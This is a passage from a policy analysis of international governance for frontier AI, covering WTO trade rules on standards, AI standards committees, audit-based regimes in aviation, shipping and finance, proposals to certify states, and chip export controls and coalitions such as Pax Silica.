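A standard that is voluntary for companies can still put some pressure on governments. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (the TBT Agreement), a government that sets mandatory product rules must base them on relevant international standards, where these exist, unless the standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to reach a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a rule serves an aim such as safety or national security and follows an international standard, WTO judges presume that it does not restrict trade unnecessarily, and a country that complains has to prove that it does.

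Peru used Article 2.4 against the European Union in a dispute that ended in 2002. An EU regulation allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard also allowed the name for a Pacific species if sellers added a qualifying word, such as the country of origin. The EU lost because it had not based its regulation on the standard.

In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a group of states had not produced an international standard, because new members could join only by invitation. An international standardising body has to be open to the relevant bodies of every WTO member. If a coalition on frontier AI wrote its standards in a closed group without China, China would have no duty to use them under Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. ISO and IEC meet the openness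 requirement, which is a good reason for a coalition to take its drafts to them even if that slows the work down.

The TBT Agreement also applies only to goods. A chip or a household robot is a good, but access to a model over the internet is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on standards for services are much weaker. The agreement's exception for inappropriate standards gives governments further freedom. If someone challenged the EU for not using ISO/IEC 42001, the EU could reasonably argue that a standard with a different concept of risk would not protect people's rights.

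An exception for security weakens these rules further. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a state to take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed, though it left the state wide discretion over what was necessary. The United States rejects even this limited review. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

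Lawyers disagree about whether Article XXI of the GATT excuses a breach of the TBT Agreement, which is a separate text. The TBT Agreement also lists national security as a legitimate aim, so a government can argue security whether or not Article XXI applies. Trade law might well push states towards a common format for documenting the AI in a household robot, but it will do much less to align their rules on models they treat as a security issue.

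### The gap at the frontier

EN 18286 is about high-risk systems. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. It instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which it calls comparable to a harmonised standard. But as the European Parliament's briefing explains, only a harmonised standard gives the presumption of conformity.

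The international committee has not filled the gap either. It has published dozens of AI standards, mostly on management, concepts and terminology. These are useful for organising a company's work, but they do not set a limit on how much a model may help someone build a biological weapon.

In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), Peter Cihon, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that ISO and IEC standards could spread good practice among AI laboratories and build trust between states, and that markets and trade rules could carry the standards across borders. He urged AI researchers to join the committees that write them. He also warned, correctly so far for frontier models, that existing standards work might neglect safety in fundamental research because it emphasized market efficiency and ethics.

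More recently, Mueller and Yoo have argued that private standards work better in practice than government regulation, without claiming that they are ideal. They argue that engineers in the industry know more than regulators can, and that rival standards can compete until the better one wins. They add that private standards cross borders more easily than laws do, because nobody has to negotiate a treaty. Under their proposal, governments would enforce companies' commitments, prevent anticompetitive behaviour and keep the threat of regulation in reserve.

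Speed is an important part of the case for voluntary standards. EU lawmakers had to rework the draft AI Act when ChatGPT appeared, and a vetoed California bill set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs shortly before the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly matched leading models with much less compute. But standards can also be slow. The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to publication, while EN 18286, a standard for just one of its articles, took nearly three and a half years from the Commission's request to publication in the Official Journal. Most of the other standards for the Act are still in development.

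Mueller and Yoo criticise ISO and IEC for having experts join through national bodies. They could fairly reply that JTC 21 has the same arrangement and that a looser body like the IETF would have moved faster. They also warn that a committee that hurries to standardise an untested method may give people only the illusion of safety. This is a real difficulty for frontier AI, because the models a test was meant for may be obsolete by the time the test has a long record of working.

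### Who fills the committee rooms

Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that big technology companies prevail in JTC 21 and that the public cannot see its minutes or find out who its members are and whose interests they represent. The Commission replied in February 2026 that companies are the main users of the standards and have much of the expertise, so it is reasonable for them to take an active part. It also cited a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

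The survey does not settle much. The Commission says it has no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An expert counted as "independent" might be a consultant with clients in the industry, which is why the complainants want consultants to name their clients. Headcounts also miss differences in time and money. Large companies often employ people who work only on standards, whereas the consumer association ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for its standards work across all fields, including AI. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness.

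Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can dominate, but they point out that it also lobbies legislatures, and that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. Their most practical suggestion is to require consensus within each group. Without that rule, a committee can declare consensus even if civil society groups hold 15 per cent of the seats and most of them object to a draft. It needs only the agreement of nearly everyone else and a genuine effort by the chair to answer the objections. But the rule would also give each group a veto and probably slow the committee further.

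Rivalry between states also causes problems in standards bodies. Mueller and Yoo cite a *Wall Street Journal* report about a leadership election at 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-phone standards, in which a candidate from Huawei was running. Representatives of other Chinese companies were expected to bring back proof that they had voted for the preferred candidate. American policy has disrupted the work as well. After Washington restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some US companies held back from technical discussions in standards meetings because they feared sharing information would break the law. The Commerce Department had to issue a rule in 2020 to let them take part again.

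Mueller and Yoo think a treaty body under direct government control would suffer more from this rivalry, and they suggest giving governments an advisory role instead of a vote. That could work for a data format, but it is hard to imagine the US or Chinese government accepting one in decisions about which models are too dangerous to train.

### Compatibility and restraint

Standards bodies have succeeded mostly where everyone gains by doing the same thing. A country that adopts its own internet protocol cuts its citizens off from people elsewhere, so nobody has to punish it for leaving the shared one. AI models don't depend on each other in this way. As Mueller and Yoo acknowledge, a developer can build a system to one country's requirements without affecting how systems work elsewhere.

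States face different incentives with a safety limit. Suppose ten states consider a limit on training. Each state that adopts it loses 5 units of income and military advantage, but reduces the expected damage from AI by 1 unit for each of the ten. If all ten adopt it, each gains 10 and loses 5, for a net gain of 5. But a state that drops out while the other nine stay in gains 9 and loses nothing. Dropping out leaves it 4 units better off whatever the others do, so if all ten reason this way, nobody adopts the limit.

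Mueller and Yoo recognise this problem at the level of companies and give three reasons a firm may still adopt a costly standard. It may fear regulation, courts may hold it liable for carelessness, or the public may turn against it for choosing the weaker of two standards. These pressures can work inside a country with a capable government, but they are much weaker across borders. D cannot credibly threaten to regulate a training run in B, and a government that wants a powerful model for its army has little to fear from a product liability suit.

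Standards can spread even when they are expensive to follow, though. The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 spread widely, largely because corporate customers demanded certificates from suppliers whose bad security would have hurt them. Buyers of frontier AI have less reason to insist on restraint, because they benefit from a more capable model while much of the danger falls on strangers.

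Standards bodies can still set common test methods for AI, a task that resembles setting compatibility standards. Developers would rather run one test than ten, and regulators learn more from results they can compare. For mobile phones, a joint standard from the IEC and the IEEE, an international association of engineers, already describes how to measure the radio energy that a user's head absorbs, while governments set the limits. The United States allows 1.6 watts per kilogram averaged over one gram of tissue, and the European Union allows 2 watts per kilogram averaged over ten grams. A shared method for measuring dangerous capabilities would similarly leave each state free to decide how much danger it accepts.

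Phones are an easy case, because a lax limit in one country mainly harms the people who live there. A lax limit on frontier models could harm people anywhere, so a coalition would need to agree on the limit as well as the method. When states have agreed on costly safety limits, as they have through the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Maritime Organization and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, they have had to back the written standard with checks on one another or with commercial pressure.

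## Audited standards in aviation, shipping and finance, and a version for AI

In aviation, shipping and finance, governments write minimum standards together and then check how well each country applies them. The checkers can rarely punish anyone themselves, but other states do so by refusing an airline new routes, holding a ship in port or telling their banks to be careful with customers from the country concerned. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar system for frontier AI, in which an international body would certify states and the certified states would restrict trade with the rest.

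### Aviation

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention, recognises in Article 1 that every state has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory". Under Article 6, a scheduled airline needs a state's permission to fly there. The treaty covers civil aircraft but not military, customs or police planes. It also created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency with 193 member states, which adopts standards in areas including airworthiness, pilot licences and air traffic control.

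Article 33 gives states a reason to meet those standards. The state that registers an aircraft certifies it as airworthy and licenses its crew, and other members must recognise those certificates and licences if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. Without this rule, an airline serving thirty countries might need thirty sets of certificates. Planes registered in a state with laxer requirements can still fly at home, but other members don't have to accept their certificates.

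A state can also opt out of a standard openly. Under Article 38, a state that finds a standard impracticable or needs a different rule must notify ICAO, which then tells every other member. When ICAO amends a standard, a state that won't change its own rules has 60 days to give notice. A plane that falls short of an airworthiness standard must carry a list of its shortcomings with its certificate and needs permission from each state it enters. Over the high seas, where no state is sovereign, ICAO's rules of the air apply without exceptions.

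ICAO's governing council can change a standard by a two-thirds vote, and the change takes effect unless a majority of members object, so parliaments don't have to ratify each change. This procedure would help with Stauffacher's treaty, which has a compute threshold that someone must keep adjusting. But letting states opt out of a standard, which does little damage when the standard covers runway markings, could be dangerous for AI, because the states most tempted to opt out would be those where firms train the largest models.

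ICAO has audited its members since 1999. Its auditors examine the national regulator, not the airlines. They ask a standard set of questions about the state's aviation law, regulations, organisation, staff, technical guidance, licensing, surveillance and handling of safety problems. When a state can't produce enough evidence on a question, ICAO issues a finding. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions rated satisfactory.

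According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, the average score in audits from 2022 to 2024 was 68.67 per cent. States scored lowest on resolving the safety problems they had identified (57.14 per cent), followed by surveillance (63.07) and having qualified technical staff (63.21). States evidently find it easier to pass a law than to follow it up for years with trained inspectors, so an AI audit that mainly covered legislation would miss the weakest part of their oversight.

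Rich countries don't automatically score well. The Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand (2026) reported a score of 70.05 per cent, lower than in its previous audit, although ICAO found no significant safety issues. Nigeria had almost the same score until it corrected many of the problems auditors had found. Omobola reports in Nigeria's *Vanguard* that a follow-up mission in 2026 raised its score to 91.45 per cent. The score measures how well a state can document its oversight, which is related to safety but isn't a direct measure of it.

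ICAO also depends on states to let its auditors in. States had ten audits or other checks postponed between 2022 and 2024. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists seven postponements and 20 completed activities for 2025. ICAO recorded 2,862 findings in 2025 and closed 985. Some published results are so old that Serkan Simitcioglu, a deputy director at ICAO, sees a need to explore time limits for them. Time limits would matter much more in AI, where a regulator that was competent three years ago might never have examined systems like those now on the market.

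ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" if it decides that a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that ICAO standards are applied. ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains that this finding concerns the state and does not necessarily mean that any airline is unsafe. ICAO publishes states' audit scores but can't ground a plane.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of foreign regulators against ICAO standards and can keep out airlines from countries whose regulators fail. When it downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines could continue their existing US flights but not add any, and US airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights as their own. The FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023. The penalty also applied to well-run airlines, which gave them a reason to press their government for a better regulator. China and the European Union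 have related policies, so a state whose airlines want to serve the world's largest markets has to meet at least some of ICAO's standards.

States that fail an audit can get help. Trager and colleagues describe how, after a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there. Small states also pool their inspectors in regional organisations, such as the one in East Africa, and ICAO now assesses the competence of these organisations too. Countries without an AI regulator could do the same.

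### Shipping

A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, called the flag state. Under the law of the sea, the flag state must ensure that the ship is seaworthy and its crew qualified, wherever it sails. But shipowners can choose their flag, and a large part of the world's fleet is registered in Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, mostly by owners based elsewhere. A registry has a weak incentive to be strict, because it earns fees from ships whose oil spills will usually reach some other country's coast. State B in the earlier example has the same weak incentive, because it earns money from a data centre while foreigners bear the risk.

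The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, sets shipping standards and has run compulsory audits of its members since 2016. Like ICAO, it has no power to enforce the results, so the pressure comes from port states. A ship in a foreign port is on that state's territory, so local officials can board it without raising a sovereignty problem. They check its certificates and condition. If they find serious defects, they can detain the ship until the owner has repaired it, and the owner loses money each day it stays in port.

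European countries and Canada coordinate these inspections under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding of 1982 and share the results in a common database. In recent years, roughly 3 to 4 per cent of their inspections have ended in detention. They also rank flags on white, grey and black lists by how often they have detained each flag's ships over three years. Ships under a flag with a bad record face more inspections, and the authorities can ban ships they detain repeatedly, so a lax flag becomes expensive to use even though it may be cheap to register under.

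Several maritime conventions require members to give ships from non-member states "no more favourable treatment" than their own. A treaty can't bind a state that never joined, but members can apply its rules to any ship that chooses to enter their ports. A coalition on frontier AI could similarly apply its rules to every firm that sells in its members' markets, wherever the firm is based.

The system weakens when enough ports stop cooperating. Since 2022, hundreds of ageing tankers have carried Russian oil despite Western sanctions. Many fly the flags of states with little capacity to supervise them, and some fly false flags. They sail mainly to ports that accept them, so the threat of detention in Rotterdam has little effect on them.

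### Finance

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Its standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses, have no legal force until members put them into national law. Since 2012, teams drawn from the members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the agreed text and published a grade. In December 2014 they found the United States "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant", the third of four grades. The EU kept several of the exemptions the assessors had criticised and faced no penalty.

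The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members agree to review one another's policies, and it publishes an annual list of about thirty banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system. These banks must hold extra capital and prepare plans for an orderly failure, but the FSB cannot compel a government to apply these requirements.

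States face much harsher penalties for weak controls on money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, has 40 recommendations, including identifying bank customers and reporting suspicious payments. Evaluators from other countries check a state's laws and, separately, whether they work, which they judge by 11 outcomes that a good system should achieve. States with serious weaknesses that have agreed to fix them go on a "grey list" for closer monitoring. The worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, go on a "black list", and FATF calls on all countries to protect their financial systems against them.

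Even grey-listing hurts a country, because foreign banks ask more questions about each payment or drop customers they consider too much trouble. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. They caution that money laundering is hard to measure, so it's unclear how much crime the better rules have prevented.

### Certifying states instead of firms

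Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which states would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to set minimum standards for civilian AI. The IAIO would certify states, not firms or models, based on whether they had put the standards into law and whether their regulators could enforce them. Each state could choose its own legal mechanism, which Trager and colleagues present as a way to preserve sovereignty.

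One version would require every certified state to issue three kinds of licence:

- Models above a compute threshold would need a licence for development and deployment. The firm would tell the regulator in advance what data, hardware and training methods it planned to use, and the firm or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. Regulators would also control access to the finished model and require protection against theft of the weights.
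- Firms that train such models would need a licence that depended on their security and past compliance.
- Large data centres would need a licence that barred them from serving unlicensed firms or projects. They would account for the chips they bought and report customers who trained frontier models.

The example thresholds in the 2023 proposal were 10²⁴ FLOPs for training a model and 1,000 data-centre chips for a building. These roughly match, since a leading chip of that time could do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a thousand of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. But a firm could stay below the chip limit by splitting a training run between several smaller data centres, and newer chips do the same work much faster. Trager and colleagues foresee both problems and suggest measuring a data centre by its total computing speed and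 adjusting the thresholds over time.

Firms would deal only with their national regulator, so a government with leading laboratories would not have to show foreign officials how its best models work. A small state could ask the IAIO to monitor firms on its behalf but would still impose any penalties itself. Outside monitoring might also be more convincing than a state's own. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, compared it to a lift inspection, which is less convincing when the building's owner does it.

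Secrecy would still make it harder to set a good compute threshold. The IAIO needs to know how much capability developers can now get from a given amount of compute, but a state may regard its firms' latest improvements as secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could accept a state's recommendation without the technical explanation. They admit that this would be less persuasive, and a rival would suspect the state of choosing a limit to suit its own companies.

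Certified states would enforce the standards through trade, refusing AI products if any part of the supply chain ran through an uncertified state. They could also withhold chips and models from such states. In the stronger version, a state would have to write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Normally each government would prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an offender. Under this rule, a government that kept trading with the offender would lose its own certificate, so governments could avoid enforcement only by collectively deciding to change the rules.

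The stronger version is also more fragile. Suppose a member sells 10 units of AI products a year to small members and 30 to one large member. If the large member leaves, staying would mean giving up 30 units of sales to keep 10, so the seller would do better to leave too. Each departure makes membership less valuable to those who remain. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off such a cascade and leave only the weaker version, if the system survived at all.

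They think the trade restrictions could survive a legal challenge. WTO judges would ask how important the aim was, how much the measure contributed to it, how much it restricted trade, and whether a milder alternative was reasonably available. In an older dispute, the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the way the ban was applied, partly because the United States in effect demanded that other countries copy its programme. In 2001, after the United States had agreed to accept different programmes of comparable effectiveness and had tried to negotiate, the Appellate Body upheld the ban. A coalition that judged results and let states choose their methods would therefore have a stronger legal case.

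### The four states again

If all four states in the earlier example have certificates, A has licensed the firm and B has licensed the data centre. Trager and colleagues don't specify whether A or B would license the model itself. D, which fears attacks on its banks, can ask the IAIO to examine whether A's regulator is doing its job. But that review would take time, and it wouldn't give D the test records for this model. D would need a separate agreement with A to get them.

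The table shows what would happen if one of the four had no certificate and the other three applied the trade rules strictly.

| State without a certificate | What the certified states do | What continues anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A (firm's home) | D refuses the firm's products, and C stops sending chips to A | Use of the model in A, and of any copies already abroad |
| B (data centre) | D refuses models trained in B, and C stops sending chips to B | Training on the chips already in B |
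| C (chip factory) | D refuses AI made with C's chips, if it reads the import rule literally | Work in every data centre that already has those chips |
| D (users) | A's firms stop selling models to D, and C stops sending it chips | Attacks on D's banks by people elsewhere |

Certification would work best against B, because the firm can move its next training run to a certified country. B would lose business quickly, so it has a strong reason to improve its regulator. This partly corrects B's incentive to be lax.

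In practice, C is Taiwan, which is not a member of the UN or ICAO, so if the IAIO were a UN agency, it might be unable to certify the most important factories in the supply chain. Trager and colleagues also consider making the IAIO an independent non-profit organisation, and their use of the word "jurisdiction" would make it easier to include Taiwan.

D might lose its certificate simply because it's poor and has no regulator. It would then lose access to the technology but still be exposed to attacks from abroad. Ho and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that an international body should help countries apply the standards, partly so that more of them have access to advanced AI. For a state like D, this help would matter more than the certificate.

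### What ports and airports have that AI lacks

A destination state can refuse to let passengers land or cargo be unloaded, and a plane it keeps out of its airspace can't crash on its territory. If a state refuses an AI model, people there can no longer buy it legally, but somebody in another country can still use it to attack that state's banks. People in the state can also download published weights or disguise their location to use the online service.

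Refusing products "whose supply chains embody" AI from an uncertified state would be harder still. Buyers can trace certified timber from forest to shop because each company along the way keeps records, but software written with help from an uncertified model may look like any other software. D could enforce the rule against large firms that sell models directly, and perhaps against cloud providers, but hardly against every product designed with AI.

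Payments cross borders electronically, as AI models can, so money laundering is in this respect a closer comparison than shipping. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) can still have an effect because most large payments pass through banks, which need licences and access to major currencies. Paid access to a frontier model goes through similar intermediaries, such as cloud companies and card networks, but someone running a copy of the weights on a private server doesn't need them.

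Stauffacher modelled his treaty on the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, which he considers a closer match for AI than aviation rules. Supervisors use both numbers and judgement to identify the banks that matter to the whole system, considering how large, connected, complex and hard to replace each bank is. His threshold similarly combines compute with demonstrated capability.

Banking is a useful guide to which AI models to cover. Only a few developers build the most capable models, just as only about thirty banks are on the FSB's list, so supervisors could watch them closely without regulating every small firm. Banking is a weaker guide to enforcement. A large bank's collapse usually hurts its home country badly, which gives the home government its own reasons to be strict, whereas much of the damage from an AI model could fall abroad. Even with those reasons, governments can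 depart from their plans in a crisis. When Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities used emergency powers to arrange its takeover by UBS instead of following the plan they had prepared. Aviation and FATF are better guides to dealing with a state that fails its audit.

Powerful states, however, tend to escape the penalties that weaker ones face. The FAA could downgrade Mexico because Mexican airlines need American passengers, but Mexico could not have put similar pressure on the United States. The EU ignored part of its poor Basel grade without penalty. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine but put it on neither of its lists, although Ukraine had asked for Russia to be blacklisted.

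States sometimes reject a product that a powerful state has certified. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, China and the EU grounded the plane before the FAA, which had certified it, did so. They rejected one aircraft type without declaring the whole American system unfit. States might similarly find it easier to block one dangerous AI model than to withdraw a certificate from the United States. Withdrawing the certificate would hurt most members more than it hurt the Americans, because those members would have to give up many of the best models.

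An all-or-nothing certificate would make this worse. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to certify states that achieve full compliance. After 25 years of audits, ICAO's members score about 69 per cent on average, and regulators understand aviation far better than AI. If the IAIO's audits were as thorough, hardly any state would pass. Members would then have to agree on a lower pass mark, and each government would argue for one it already met. The IAIO might do better to publish detailed results, as ICAO does, and let states respond to particular weaknesses.

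Few countries could apply for certification yet. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that only the European Union had binding, economy-wide AI law in all four areas it studied. Japan and Kenya had economy-wide instruments in every area, but none was binding. If the IAIO required binding law, most of the twenty would have to legislate first.

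Trager and colleagues point out that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Much of this improvement came from better engines and instruments, but much also came from investigating each accident and changing the rules afterwards. The Chicago Convention requires the state where a serious accident happens to hold an inquiry, and allows the state where the aircraft is registered to send observers. AI has no comparable record of investigated failures from which to write standards, and the worst failures might be too damaging to learn from in this way. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions, though it credits ICAO and the IMO with combining standards, audits and incident investigation in one system. An AI body could start with investigations,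 which would require states to share information about accidents but not to accept a verdict on their regulators.

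## Access to chips, models and markets as leverage

Trager and colleagues propose that an international body audit states and that certified members cut off trade with those that fail. A state can also apply pressure without an audit by setting its own conditions for supplying something that a foreign firm or government needs. In frontier AI, this is mostly advanced chips and access to the best models, and the United States has the strongest position in both. The European Union's leverage comes from its large market.

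### American rules that follow a chip abroad

An export control is a national restriction on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls that matter most for AI. Since October 2022 it has limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a rule covering only exports from the United States would miss them. BIS controls them through its foreign direct product rule, which applies to chips made abroad if their production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment, as it does at nearly every advanced factory. The controls still apply after a chip is first sold, so a Malaysian company may need an American licence to resell it to a buyer in a third country, even if no American takes part in the sale.

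America's allies have resisted US export controls on foreign firms before. In June 1982 the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and foreign firms using American technology under licence, from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the United States had no jurisdiction over those firms. Britain and France ordered companies to disregard the ban, and a Dutch court ordered one firm to deliver its goods. Washington lifted the measures that November. European manufacturers could defy the ban because they could build much of the equipment themselves. A data centre that needs next year's chips has no comparable supplier, so a similar order from its government would help it little.

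On 15 November 2026 BIS extended its controls to chip rental. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to use them remotely in other countries' data centres, and BIS (2026) presented the new rule as a way to stop them evading the existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

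The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is very little for frontier AI. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, 750 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ FLOPs. The rule therefore covers a lot of ordinary commercial computing, although it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

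The rule also covers chips that a foreign data centre already owns. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator abroad needs new authorisation if it later starts renting out its chips in a way that the rule restricts. In the earlier example, state C could refuse the next shipment to B but could not control the chips already there. Here the United States claims a say in how B's data centre uses those chips. American officials still can't enter the building, but they can put the operator on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods. The operator would then struggle to replace its hardware. BIS has also said it may respond with import restrictions if a country tolerates evasion.

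BIS may not have legal authority for every part of the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. Foreign operators already serving the covered companies have 90 days to get a licence, which leaves them little time to wait for a court to decide.

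Governments can respond by supervising data centres more closely. Shortly before BIS issued the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The disclosures would give Malaysia information for its own use, but would also help it persuade Washington to keep allowing chip sales.

### Chips in return for regulation

American chip controls are mainly meant to hold back China. Two 2024 proposals would have used the same control over supply to get governments to regulate frontier AI.

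Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, named his proposal "Chips for Peace" after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also coordinate to prevent non-members from undercutting them, and could use tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing.

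In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) worked out the exchange of chips for regulation in more detail. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and check whether states complied. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would bar its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. He took the design from Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which ties exports of nuclear material to the IAEA's safeguards. A state that failed the check could import chips again once it had fixed the problem.

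The agreement would need few active members. Belfield counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as the important suppliers, and many steps in making AI chips depend on just one to three companies. By contrast, each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Buyers would also find it hard to stockpile chips, because each generation soon goes out of date. If chip speed doubled every two years, a country cut off for four years would have hardware a quarter as fast as everyone else's.

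Belfield would exempt almost all other electronics, since state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of even high-end chips. To track these AI chips, governments could begin with a registry based on reports from six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Later, the chips themselves might enforce some of the rules.

Suppliers would lose sales by refusing customers, so they need a reason to take part. Belfield argues that a supplier with strict rules at home wouldn't want to equip a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. This is plausible where the supplier fears harm from the models that firms would train there. It is less plausible where one member expects another to fill the order, so the agreement would have to bind all five members.

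Belfield also raises several objections to his own plan. Controls encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. He judged in 2024, however, that smuggling was fairly small and that self-sufficient rivals were years if not decades away. States such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent having to ask permission, as many states without nuclear weapons resent the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China might see the agreement as hostile, but he replies that it would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the existing controls don't.

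The safeguards would be hardest to apply to the United States. If it failed the agency's review, Taiwan would have to stop delivering chips to the American companies that design many of them, and the Netherlands would have to withhold equipment from an ally it depends on for its defence. Neither is likely. The agreement could still bind the United States through American law, but the threat of losing chips would work mainly on other countries.

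American policy has since moved away from Belfield's exchange. The November rule depends on who owns the customer and on where chips might leak, so even a country with an excellent AI regulator would get no exemption for Chinese customers of its data centres.

### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition built around the supply chain, with allies including Japan, South Korea and Israel. The European Union, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined on 23 June 2026, the Polish outlet XYZ reported in *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. By November, the coalition had 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

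On 15 November ten of them signed the San Francisco Declaration: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure covers assets such as the ports, power supplies and data networks that AI supply chains depend on.

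They also resolve to set up working groups. The five proposed so far cover policies that favour innovation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and the security of AI systems. *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

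These commitments barely affect each government's legal powers. The signatories reaffirm the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies", so each keeps its own rules. They don't promise to sell one another chips or models, and they set no safety test for frontier AI. The coalition therefore has several of the suppliers that Belfield's plan needs but none of the regulation he wanted in exchange. It could move closer to his plan if the security working group agreed on standards and members made trade depend on them.

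Before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments were concerned about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy. The concern about definitions has some basis in the final text, because "knowledge" that might give someone "undue economic leverage" could cover much ordinary research. A footnote says that for some participants "super intelligence" means artificial intelligence. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

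China objects to this approach. VOA (2026) reported that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the technology should benefit all of humanity and opposed closed groupings that divide countries by ideology. The State Department had said when Pax Silica began that it was not meant to isolate any country. China has its own leverage as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent, according to International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard.

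In July China launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which has grown to 37 members. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Australia and Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Days later, Australia agreed to a dialogue with China on AI safety, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of practical cooperation on AI in health care and manufacturing. The declaration did not require either country to deal only with the American side, and neither treated Pax Silica as a reason to do so.

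### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

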